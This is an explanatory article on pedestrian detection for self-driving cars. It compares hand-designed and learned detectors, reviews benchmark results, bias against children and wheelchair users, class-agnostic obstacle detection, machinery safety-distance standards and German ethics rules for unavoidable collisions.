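Detectors did better on people with a bent elbow than on people with straight arms, by 4.9 points. People with a bent elbow are often carrying a bag, pushing a cart or holding a phone, so this is mildly reassuring about such people. But a bent elbow is a crude proxy for these activities, because a phone barely changes a person's outline, while a large box can hide half of it.

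Whether a person's legs were visible mattered more than any of these factors. When something covered an ankle, knee or hip, the miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an eye, ear or nose. This gives some reason to worry about wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and partly covered by the chair, but the study had no category for them or for people lying down.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification (2026)* covers a related problem, telling manual wheelchairs from powered ones so that automated vehicles can serve their users. Every network recognised powered chairs less reliably than manual ones, though the test had only 47 images of powered chairs. The networks can only use labels from a fixed list, so they can mislabel an unfamiliar mobility aid with high confidence. In the Tempe crash, wrong labels led the software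 to forecast the wrong path. A car that mistook a powered wheelchair for a parked motorcycle could make a similar error.

Official tests do little to fill this gap. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, has used new crash-avoidance tests since January 2026. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) defines four human targets: an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. The pedestrians walk or run in every scenario, and none of the targets uses a wheelchair. For people lying down, the best public evidence is still the Cruise dragging and the Zoox recall.

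### Where the gaps come from

A shortage of examples is the usual explanation, but it does not account for every gap. Children were scarce, making up 3% of the people in the images used by Li and colleagues and 7% in Brandão's. In the posture study, however, three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, and detectors missed them more often than those with bent arms. Wilson and colleagues tried to compensate for scarcity by making each darker-skinned person count three times in training. On the strict overlap test, scores rose by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and 3.6 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only 1.2 points.

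Li and colleagues also randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults to check whether the imbalance had distorted their result. The gap stayed the same, which is unsurprising because a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as the full set. The detectors had already been trained, so the check doesn't show whether more children in the training images would help.

Image size probably explains much of the gap for children. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. Suppose a detector needs people to be at least 50 pixels tall, and a 1.75-metre adult reaches that size at 35 metres. A 1.10-metre child reaches it only at 22 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to brake hard, which leaves 1.5 seconds to react to the adult and 0.6 seconds to react to the child. Li and colleagues found that children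 and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, which fits this explanation. Size can't explain the posture gaps, because they persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall.

Inconsistent labels particularly affect people with belongings. Wilson and colleagues note that the large image collection MS COCO generally leaves suitcases and umbrellas outside the "person" box, while the driving images they tested on often include them. If a person is half a metre wide and their suitcase adds 40 centimetres, a detector trained on MS COCO might outline the person perfectly, yet its box would cover only 56% of the labelled one. It would pass at the 50% standard but fail at 75%. In nuScenes, as the first section described, the labels for wheelchairs don't count at all.

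Filters against false alarms can widen a small gap in miss rates between groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their posture study at several confidence thresholds. With no threshold, a general-purpose detector called YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of people, and the gap between people with their legs together and those with their legs apart was 4.6 points. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 27.5% and the gap was 14.8 points. A high threshold filters out far more people from a group whose scores run slightly low. Cascade R-CNN gave most pedestrians high scores, and its gap was only 2.9 points even at 0.75. Filtering may have had a similar effect in the Honda and the Mazda, since carmakers have good reason to suppress needless braking, but nobody has shown that it did.

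Training on more relevant images does not reliably close all of these gaps. When the researchers trained a smaller YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images, its leg gap at the 0.75 threshold fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but its gap between front and side views grew from 4.7 to 7.2 points.

### Would a hand-written rule treat people more equally?

Most of the 33 detectors that Brandão compared were partly hand-built, like Dalal and Triggs's edge-based detector. Twenty-seven of them missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. The six that relied on edge directions alone missed children 1.15 times as often as adults, and the two deep networks 1.86 times as often. But the test images contained only about 40 children, and neither of those differences was statistically significant, so the results don't show that hand-designed measurements are fairer.

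Suppose a designer writes a rule by hand that tells a lidar system to report a person wherever a cluster of points rises at least 1 metre above the ground. The limit screens out litter bins, low bollards and most dogs, but also a typical two-year-old, who is about 87 centimetres tall. The rule will miss the child however close the car gets, whereas a learned detector that misses a toddler in one picture may find her in the next.

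The one-metre limit can also exclude people taller than a metre. If the lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they land 28 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so the highest beam to hit a child may land almost that far below the top of her head. At that distance, the rule is certain to report people only if they are taller than about 1.28 metres, roughly the height of an eight-year-old. Halving the limit to 50 centimetres would allow the rule to report the toddler once she was near enough, but it would also report the bins and the larger dogs. It would still exclude an adult lying on the road, whose body rises perhaps 30 centimetres.

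A hand-written rule therefore misses people who don't fit the designer's idea of what a person looks like. But height does not depend on skin tone, and reflective strips would not split a body into pieces as long as the laser still registered it. Anyone with a growth chart can also work out which children the rule excludes before a car drives, whereas Li's annotators had to label some 20,000 people to find the gap in learned detectors. Because it would miss all toddlers, such a detector could not be a car's only means of noticing people. It would do less harm alongside a learned detector, provided it could add detections but not veto them. Lowering the height limit to 20 centimetres would cover nearly everyone, standing or lying, but the rule would then report almost any sizeable object rather than only people.

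## How do hand-designed and learned pedestrian detectors compare?

Most of the "hand-designed" pedestrian detectors that researchers compare with neural networks are only partly hand-built. Designers chose the measurements, and the detectors, such as Dalal and Triggs's, learned how to weight them from training data.

### How a classical detector works

Dalal and Triggs's detector scores windows of the image one at a time, each 64 pixels wide and 128 tall. For each pixel, it subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the brightness above from the brightness below. If those brightnesses are 40 on the left, 100 on the right, 66 above and 74 below, the differences are 60 and 8, so the change in brightness has a strength of $\sqrt{60^2+8^2}\approx 60.5$ and runs about 8 degrees from horizontal. Nearly horizontal changes like this occur along vertical edges, such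 as the side of a leg.

The detector then divides the window into 128 cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram for each cell. Each histogram has nine bins covering 20 degrees of direction each, and every pixel adds its edge strength to the bins nearest its edge direction. The histograms record roughly which way edges run in each part of the window but not their exact positions, so raising an arm slightly changes them little.

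Sunlight makes all these differences larger than shade does. To cancel the effect, the detector takes overlapping squares of four cells and divides each square's 36 numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling the brightness of the scene then leaves the result unchanged. A window contains 105 such squares, which gives 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier combines them into one score:

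$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{3780}x_{3780} + b$$

The $x$ values are the measurements and the $w$ values are their weights. For example, a large positive weight on vertical edges near the bottom of the window raises the score of any window that contains legs. If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a person.

Dalal and Triggs set the weights with a support vector machine, a training method that picks them and the offset $b$ to minimise

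$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1-y_i s_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an example window with a person and −1 for one without. The sum penalises every example that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, the other term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance. The training photographs, as *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) describes them, contained 1,208 pedestrians, plus 1,218 images with nobody in them. After a first round of training, Dalal and Triggs ran the detector on the empty images, added its false alarms to the examples and trained it again.

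Moving in steps of 8 pixels, the detector checks 73 × 45 = 3,285 windows in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, then repeats the search on shrunken copies to find people who appear larger. One pedestrian usually sets off several overlapping windows, so a final hand-written rule, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the best window and deletes its neighbours. Many networks still use this rule, which can delete the window around a real person standing close behind another.

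A convolutional neural network also slides small filters across the image, but training sets the numbers inside the filters in its many layers, not just the weights at the end.

### From 95% to below 1% on one benchmark

For more than a decade, researchers measured progress on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, a collection of video from a car driving through Los Angeles, with 4,024 frames set aside for testing. The usual score is the log-average miss rate. It takes the share of pedestrians missed, $m_k$, at nine threshold settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and averages them on a logarithmic scale:

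$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\ln m_k\Big)$$

If the miss rate falls evenly on that scale from 40% at the strictest setting to 10% at the loosest, the score is 20%. Even at the strictest setting, a car with a camera taking 12 images a second would get a false alarm about every eight seconds, so a real system needs further filtering. The standard test also counts only "reasonable" pedestrians, who are at least 50 pixels tall and 65% visible.

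*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) is the source of the table's figures up to 2014, and *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* is the source of the later ones.

| Detector | Year | What it measures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola–Jones | 2003 | Simple light and dark patterns | 95% |
| ChnFtrs | 2009 | Edge directions and colour | 56% |
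| SquaresChnFtrs | 2014 | The same, over squares of any size | 35% |
| Katamari | 2014 | Adds motion and nearby people | 22% |
| Checkerboards | 2015 | Edges and colour through 61 filters | 18.5% |
| CompACT-Deep | 2015 | Hand-designed and learned features | 11.7% |
| MS-CNN | 2016 | Learned features only | 10.0% |
| AR-Ped | 2019 | Learned features only | 6.5% |

Part of this fall came from a change in training images rather than from better detectors. SquaresChnFtrs missed 50% of pedestrians when trained on the older collection that Dalal and Triggs had used, and 35% when trained on Caltech itself. Most of the other progress before 2015 came from better measurements, which designers found largely by trial and error. Knowledge about the human figure seems to have added very little. InformedHaar, a detector with measurements shaped around pedestrians, missed 34.6%, compared with 34.8% for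 SquaresChnFtrs, which had no such tailoring.

As late as 2014, Omran and colleagues saw no clear evidence that deep networks could learn better features for pedestrian detection than people had designed. That changed within about two years, starting with detectors that combined the two approaches. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), Zhang, Benenson and colleagues used hand-designed detectors to propose windows and a network to rescore them. An early network, AlexNet, cut the miss rate of a weak proposer from 48% to 28.5% but raised that of Checkerboards, a stronger hand-designed detector, from 16% to 21%. AlexNet tended to give high scores to windows that were slightly off the pedestrian. A stronger network, with an added step to correct the boxes, lowered Checkerboards' miss rate to 11%. *Pushing the Limits of Deep CNNs for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) reported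 a miss rate of 9.53% with learned features alone and a lower one when hand-designed features were added. Fully learned detectors later outperformed these combinations.

Zhang and colleagues also had people take the test. Experts marked pedestrians in single frames shown in random order, so they couldn't use motion. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detector made ten times as many errors as the experts. While checking the results, the researchers also found mistakes in the benchmark's labels and redrew them. On the new labels, Checkerboards scores 15.8%.

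*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) gives the human miss rate as 0.88%. OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech* leaderboard lists LSFM, a network from *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023), at 0.87%. So for reasonably visible people in Los Angeles daylight, learned detectors have caught up with humans looking at still pictures. For heavily hidden people, LSFM's miss rate is 19.5%, compared with 77.5% for Checkerboards on the older labels.

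### Where detection stood in 2025 and 2026

Detectors now do so well on Caltech that it can measure little further improvement, but they do worse on harder collections. CityPersons contains street scenes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists ten networks published between 2018 and 2022 that score from 8.7% to 11.0% on the CityPersons "reasonable" pedestrians. When more than 35% of the person is hidden, the scores range from 32.6% to 53.3%. On CrowdHuman, whose images average 23 people each, *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) gives 38.9% as a state-of-the-art result, from a network built for crowds.

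Detectors small enough to run on modest computers do worse. *Real-time Traffic Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that large ones need more powerful onboard computers, which increase a car's fuel use or reduce its range. In *DensePed-Lite*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared recent networks with at most 4 million adjustable weights. On CityPersons, these networks found between 50% and 53% of the pedestrians, and about a fifth of their detections were false. These figures aren't comparable with a log-average miss rate, and some of the shortfall probably comes from shrinking the images from 2,048 pixels wide to 640, which reduces a person 50 pixels tall to about 16. Even a much larger network, Faster R-CNN, found only 51% in the same comparison.

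The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of network. ALFNet, a pedestrian detector from 2018, has a respectable log-average miss rate of 12% on CityPersons, but that figure averages over several settings, and a car has to run at one. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' posture study, ALFNet missed 7% of people with no threshold, 34% at a threshold of 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75.

Feifel and colleagues show that the "reasonable" filter used in the standard scores can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car, because it judges visibility from rectangles. They propose using pixel-by-pixel outlines to identify the people who matter most, which they define as clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. An adult appears that tall within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. They also propose treating two boxes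 around one real pedestrian as a lesser fault than a "ghost" detection in empty road. Both changes make sense for a car, but the scores above don't include them.

Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* mentions a detection rate above 99% as a usual safety expectation and says that current networks don't meet it. That standard is hard to meet with a single image. But even with repeated chances to detect someone, a detector that misses a third of half-hidden people in each image leaves the rest of the system a lot to correct.

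### Streets the detector has never seen

Most benchmark scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same collection, but Hasan and colleagues trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another. The table gives four of their results as log-average miss rates. "Plain" Faster R-CNN is a general object detector, and the "tailored" version is adjusted for pedestrians in ways such as different candidate box shapes and finer search steps. CSP is a network designed for pedestrians, and Cascade R-CNN is another general detector.

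| Detector | Caltech, trained there | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, tailored | 8.7% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 12.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 52.4% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The miss rate of CSP, a pedestrian-specific detector, more than doubled on Caltech when it was trained on European images instead, while that of Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, rose by only 2.6 points. Adapting Faster R-CNN to pedestrians improved its results on the dataset it was trained on but worsened them on Caltech when it was trained elsewhere. Hasan and colleagues conclude that designers had fitted pedestrian detectors to the benchmarks. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), again found that general detectors usually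 perform better on datasets they weren't trained on.

The training set explains much of the alarming result in the last column. Caltech's training images show only 1,273 different people, compared with about 19,000 in CityPersons. They average one person for every three images, so a detector trained on them gets almost no examples of crowds.

Cascade R-CNN detected pedestrians better after training on varied images from other sources than after training on the dataset it was tested on. Hasan and colleagues trained it first on a large mix of surveillance and street images, then on EuroCity Persons, a collection from 12 European countries. Its miss rate on Caltech was 2.5% without training on any Caltech images, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech. On CityPersons, the same approach gave a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with 11.2% after training on CityPersons. SAM3, a more recent general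 model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, goes further by finding people without any task-specific training. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* tests it as a way to produce labels for other detectors.

Detectors with hand-designed features also have this problem, because their weights are still learned from training data. SquaresChnFtrs missed 56% of people on busy shopping streets when trained on Dalal and Triggs's photographs, and 76% when trained on Caltech. Dalal and Triggs's collection was older and far smaller, but it included beaches and mountains as well as cities. Omran and colleagues drew the same lesson from these results in 2014, that a few varied pedestrians make better training data than many similar ones.

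Some networks lost their whole advantage over a good classical detector when they were tested on a new continent, but the more general ones kept it. On the corrected Caltech labels, the classical detector Checkerboards, which was trained on Caltech, missed 15.8% of pedestrians. Among the networks trained in Europe, the tailored Faster R-CNN missed 21.1% and ALFNet 17.8%, while CSP missed 12.1% and Cascade R-CNN 8.8%.

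### Darkness, rain and odd situations

Caltech and CityPersons contain only daytime images, and Hasan and colleagues used only the daytime part of EuroCity Persons. The fall from 95% to under 1% therefore doesn't measure how well detectors work at night, when the Tempe crash happened. A direct comparison would require testing both kinds of detector on the same dark or rainy images, and the benchmark results above don't include such a test.

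We can infer only a little from the designs. Dalal and Triggs's scaling step cancels overall brightness, so it handles evenly dim scenes well. It cannot restore an edge that the camera never recorded, such as the outline of a black coat against a black road. In a nearly uniform patch, it also magnifies whatever is left, which is mostly sensor noise. Rain adds streaks and reflections, which also have edges. A network receives the same poor pixels, but if it has trained on enough night images, it can use evidence from a wider area, such as a pair of lit shoes below a dark shape.

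Neither kind of detector works well if the camera collects too little light. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* calls colour cameras ineffective at night and recommends pairing them with thermal ones. Researchers added a thermal channel to a hand-designed detector in 2015, and later built networks that use both colour and thermal images and weight a day branch and a night branch by the estimated light level. At night, the choice of sensor probably matters more than whether the features are hand-designed or learned.

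There is better evidence on unusual situations for one classical detector, Checkerboards. Zhang and colleagues set it to one false alarm per ten images and sorted all 402 false alarms and 148 missed pedestrians by hand. The false alarms on background were mostly on vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The detector missed people who were small or partly hidden, and it gave low scores to cyclists and to people seen from the side, probably because most of the people in its training examples were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car. Surprisingly, low contrast and blur did not explain its low scores, although this was daytime video. The low scores for people seen from the side add to the doubt about whether a classical detector would have helped in Tempe, where the woman was side-on to the car.

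### Clothing that confuses a detector

People can also make a detector fail deliberately. Researchers have used optimisation to produce printed patterns that lower a network's score for the wearer, and some have hidden people from person detectors in experiments. The effect tends to weaken when the fabric folds, the distance changes or a different network is used. Small changes can also cause a wrong label. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks recalls a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it that one network for autonomous driving classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

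Hand-designed features limit what a printed pattern can exploit, since a detector that measures only edge directions ignores colour. Such a detector can still be fooled, because bold stripes are edges too, and anyone with a linear detector's weights can look up how much each edge counts. A rule based on lidar shape is harder to fool this way, because ink doesn't change the distance to a jacket. Deliberate evasion is a minor worry in traffic, as few pedestrians want to be invisible to cars. The reflective strips that caused the Honda and the Mazda to fail in the IIHS tests did so by accident, since workers wear them to be seen.

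### The bitter lesson and a reply to it

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a general argument from this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observes that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and more general methods that exploit growing computing power overtake these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, he says, researchers discarded hand-designed edges and features for networks with only convolution and certain invariances built in. He argues that the contents of the world are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only the means of learning them.

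Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied about a week later. He pointed out that convolution is itself a human design. It builds in the fact that a person looks much the same in the left and right halves of a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. He thought the taped stop sign showed what can go wrong when designers leave such structure out. People know that stop signs are red and recognise red under most kinds of light, which the network could not do. He also argued that labelled training sets are a form of human knowledge, and that solutions should be compared by their total cost, including data, electricity and engineering. He put the computers in a self-driving car at about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

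The main trend supports Sutton. The best purely hand-designed detector in the Caltech table missed 18.5%, and four years later a network missed 6.5% on the same labels. Tailoring for pedestrians also closely followed his pattern. It improved Faster R-CNN by 8.7 points on CityPersons, the dataset it was trained on, but made it 3.5 points worse on Caltech, which it had not seen. His claim that built-in knowledge can hold back progress has some support too. In the mixed systems of 2016, the network received only the windows that a hand-designed detector had proposed, so it could not recover a pedestrian that the detector had missed.

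In one result in the table, though, the tailored Faster R-CNN beat the plain one by 5.5 points on CityPersons, when both were trained only on Caltech's few pedestrians. This fits the idea that built-in structure helps most when examples are scarce. The earlier history fits it too, since hand-designed features performed about as well as networks when the standard Caltech training set held about 1,600 pictures of pedestrians. CrowdHuman now has about 340,000 people, but networks also grew larger over the same years, so data can't explain all of their later gains. For people who rarely appear in road data, such as wheelchair users, the amount of training data may still be closer to 2014 levels than to 2026 levels.

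New networks still contain some hand-designed structure. DensePed-Lite has a formula that lowers a box's score when the network is unsure where the box's edges are. Wang and colleagues chose to subtract the uncertainty, so that it can only reduce confidence, and how strongly it does so is learned in training. Of their three additions, this one produced the largest gain by itself, raising average precision on CityPersons from 59.6% to 61.3%. But the formula encodes a general rule about uncertainty and nothing about what people look like, which makes it close to the sort of structure Sutton would allow.

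These numbers don't show whether built-in structure helps when errors are dangerous, because every benchmark here counts all missed pedestrians equally, whether they are on a distant pavement or five metres from the bumper. A hand-built part could lower average accuracy and still save lives if its failures were easier to foresee.

### Average accuracy and predictable failure

A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians at random would score better on a benchmark than one that misses 5%, all of them more than 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car can stop well within that distance, so it loses almost nothing by using the second detector, whereas the first might miss a child at 10 metres. On a faster road, the car would have to slow down to use the second detector safely, but its designers would know in advance by how much.

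An engineer can calculate exactly why a hand-designed detector gave one image window a low score, which is a real advantage in an investigation, but cannot tell from its design which pedestrians it will miss. Zhang and colleagues write that most of the mistakes of Checkerboards, one such detector, "are well characterised", but they found this out by sorting 550 errors after the test, and anyone can do the same for a network. They could not have learned beforehand that Checkerboards struggled with cyclists by inspecting its 61 filters and boosted decision trees, and even Dalal and Triggs's simpler detector has 3,780 weights to inspect.

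Fraunhofer suggests that designers state the conditions in which they rely on a network, for instance people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden, and then test whether it performs well enough within them. That would make the network's failures somewhat more like those of the second detector, but a network that did well on test images could still miss someone within those conditions. Designers can say for certain who will be missed only if the rule is short enough to work through by hand, like the height limit on lidar points. So far, rules that short have been able to detect an obstacle but not identify it as a person.

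## Does a machine need to know that an obstacle is a person?

A car that avoids every solid obstacle also avoids people, even if it can't tell them from bollards. On this basis, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue mathematically for class-agnostic detection, which finds obstacles without identifying what they are. They accept that labels make a car drive better, but argue that it can avoid collisions without them. If they are right, hand-built detectors become much more practical, because a short written rule can find an obstacle in lidar data but has not yet been able to identify a person.

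### The argument from occupied space

Bansal and colleagues treat a trip as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the car must reach its destination within a time limit without entering any space that an obstacle occupies. Time runs in steps, up to a last step $N$, and there are $M$ obstacles, each covering a patch of ground. Let $c_i(t)$ equal 1 if the car is clear of obstacle $i$'s patch at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. Let $d(j)$ equal 1 if the car is at its destination at step $j$ and 0 if it isn't. In this simplified notation, a trip's score $r$ is

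$$r=\sum_{j=0}^{N} d(j)\prod_{t=0}^{j-1}\big[c_1(t)\times c_2(t)\times\dots\times c_M(t)\big]$$

For each step $j$ at which the car might arrive, the formula checks the car's position at every earlier step against every obstacle. A check gives 1 if the car was clear of that obstacle and 0 if it wasn't, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. So a trip scores 1 if the car arrives without having touched anything, and 0 otherwise. (This assumes that the trip ends on arrival, since the sum would otherwise count every further step at the destination.)

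The second form merges all the patches into one region, their union. A single check, $c(t)$, equals 1 if the car is outside that region at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't:

$$r=\sum_{j=0}^{N} d(j)\prod_{t=0}^{j-1}c(t)$$

The second form has one check per step instead of $M$. The two forms are equal because being outside every obstacle means being outside the combined region they cover. Suppose a pedestrian, a litter bin and a parked van are near the road, and the car enters the pedestrian's patch at step 4. In the first form, the three checks for that step give 0, 1 and 1, which multiply to 0. In the second, the single check gives 0 because her patch is part of the combined region. The calculation therefore requires only a map of the occupied ground, without identifying the obstacles or separating one from the next.

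Bansal and colleagues simplify the task further. The car needs an obstacle's height only to decide whether it can pass underneath, as it can with an overhead sign. Otherwise, it needs the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that it must not cross. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early, which is merely uncomfortable, but overestimating it may make the car brake too late, so designers need a firm limit on overestimates. In their tests, the researchers allowed 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, or 1.1 metres for an obstacle 20 metres away.

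The algebra is correct, but it leaves out several things, each of which can make the kind of obstacle matter. Obstacles can move, so the car must predict which ground they will occupy at every future step, but the formula takes this as given. It scores every collision as 0, whether the car hits a woman or a bin, and whatever the car does afterwards. It also assumes that no obstacle overlaps the destination, which is false for a machine whose job is to cut something.

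### Light curtains and safety distance

Factories already protect workers without recognising them. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine, such as a press. The machine stops if anything breaks a beam, so an arm and a broom handle of the same thickness both stop it. The international standard for positioning such devices, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines their detection zone as the space in which they detect "a specified test piece".

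The curtain must be far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a hand can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

$$S=(K\times T)+D_{DS}+Z$$

$S$ is the distance from the detection zone to the danger, $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, and $T$ is the time from detection until the machine is safe. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the device before triggering it, and $Z$ allows for factors such as measurement error. $K$ is 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 millimetres, designers may recalculate with the slower one, but they can't go below 500. For example, with a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and a reach of 208 millimetres, the faster speed gives 508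 millimetres and the slower one 448, so the curtain goes 500 millimetres from the danger.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers' association, works through a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds and has a three-dimensional scanner watching the space around it. The scanner reliably detects objects at least 55 millimetres thick, which is roughly an upper arm, so a forearm could get through first. The standard sets that reach at 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 millimetres. With 50 millimetres for error in locating the person and another 55 because the arm may have to enter the zone fully before the scanner detects it, the distance is

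$$S=(1600\times0.3)+388+50+55=973\ \text{mm}$$

If the scanner detects only objects at least 70 millimetres thick, a whole outstretched arm could get through, so the reach rises to 850 millimetres and the distance to 1,450. At 200 millimetres, the largest test piece that the standards allow for detecting a body, the distance is 1,580 millimetres. Designers can therefore use a cruder detector if they have room to place it further away.

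These detectors can't recognise a person, but their designers used facts about people, such as walking speed and arm length, to decide where to put each detector. The standard covers only people aged 14 and over, and it leaves out running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds and reach the robot in the first example before it stopped.

Even these scanners must distinguish the floor from everything else. DGUV recommends keeping the detection zone above the floor so that the scanner doesn't detect the floor as an obstacle. But if the gap is more than 200 millimetres, someone could get under the zone undetected. A car's lidar has a similar problem telling low obstacles from the road surface.

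For a moving machine, the current edition adds the distance the machine travels while stopping. For example, a warehouse robot might move at 1.5 metres per second, need 0.2 seconds to react, and then brake at 3 metres per second squared for 0.5 seconds. It would travel 0.3 metres before braking and 0.375 metres while braking. In the same 0.7 seconds, someone walking towards it would cover 1.12 metres. The robot must therefore begin to react when the person is still about 1.8 metres away, plus the usual allowances.

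This calculation assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, which is sensible if nobody knows which way they will go. The same assumption would be impractical on a street. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop, and a person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. A car designed as if everyone were about to step in front of it would have to slow down for almost anyone on an ordinary pavement. Unlike a city with its cars, a factory can keep people away from a running machine and can stop it with little risk of hurting anyone.

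### Predicting movement

The simplest reason for a car to identify an obstacle is to avoid preparing for every movement that any kind of obstacle could make. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that classification helps to predict movement and plan manoeuvres. They add that a system that can't measure speeds reliably must assume they are high.

The runtime check in *Perception Simplex* works out everywhere an obstacle could get to, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. The car brakes if that region overlaps its own planned position at any moment before it could stop. The greatest possible acceleration depends on what the obstacle is. An object that starts from rest and accelerates at $a$ for $t$ seconds covers $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so in two seconds a pedestrian accelerating at 1 metre per second squared covers 2 metres, a motorcycle accelerating at 5 covers 10, and a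 post stays where it is. Without labels, the car must allow 10 metres around all three.

The Tempe crash shows the danger of trusting labels too much, because the software predicted the woman's path from the goals it attached to "vehicle" and "bicycle" instead of extending her measured movement. A moving object's measured motion often predicts its path better than its label does. Labels help most with stationary objects, because a child waiting at the kerb and a post both have a speed of zero, but only the child may run into the road.

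Knowing about people also matters when nobody is visible. In the Santa Monica crash, a girl came out from behind an SUV that the Waymo car was never going to hit. To slow down in advance, a car would need to know that children were likely to be nearby, and a map of occupied ground can't provide that. Bansal and colleagues point out that a car needn't detect an obstacle completely hidden behind another, since it would have to hit the one in front first. That is true of their example, a wall between two carriageways, but less so when the hidden obstacle is a person who can move into the car's path.

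### When hitting the animal may be safer

*Perception Simplex* describes a collision that a car perhaps should not avoid. A deer jumps in front of a car that has learned driving software and a class-agnostic runtime check. If the software fails to detect the deer, the check brakes, which may prevent or at least soften the collision and gives the software more time to react. Once the software detects the deer, the check releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The paper's reason is that hitting the deer may be the best way to avoid a more serious collision with other vehicles, and the check cannot judge whether it is.

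An invented example shows how braking could make things worse. Two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the second car hits the first about 3.4 seconds after the first begins to brake, at a relative speed of 38 km/h. Almost everyone would accept that risk to avoid hitting a person, because a pedestrian hit at 100 km/h will very probably die, but many people would not accept it to avoid hitting a deer. The deer is still a moral patient, and hitting one at that speed can also injure the people in the car, so the right choice isn't obvious, but it depends on knowing that the obstacle is a deer.

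This design therefore leaves the moral choice entirely to the learned software. The check compares positions and not labels, so if the software mistook a child for a deer, the check would count the child as detected and release the brakes. The check might not have helped in the Tempe crash either. *Perception Simplex* lists that crash as one in which changing labels led the software to ignore a pedestrian's existence. But according to the NTSB's log, the software had registered an object from 5.6 seconds before impact, so a check that looks only for missing objects would probably have found nothing to correct.

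### What the German rules require a car to perceive

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) tried to settle such choices in advance. The transport ministry appointed 14 experts, including philosophers, lawyers, engineers and theologians, with the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio as chair. They wrote 20 propositions, and the German cabinet adopted a plan to carry them out, according to Traffic Technology Today.

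The commission held that automated driving is ethically required if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the rules for dangerous situations put protecting human life first, and a car must accept damage to property before injury to people. Under the commission's rules, a car must also accept harm to an animal if that prevents injury to a person. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by characteristics such as age or sex.

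The Next Web's *Germany's self-driving car solution* (2017) illustrates the ranking with a dog that freezes on a motorway. The car could swerve into the guard rail or oncoming traffic, brake hard, or hit the dog. If swerving and braking would both endanger people, the commission's rule requires the car to hit the dog.

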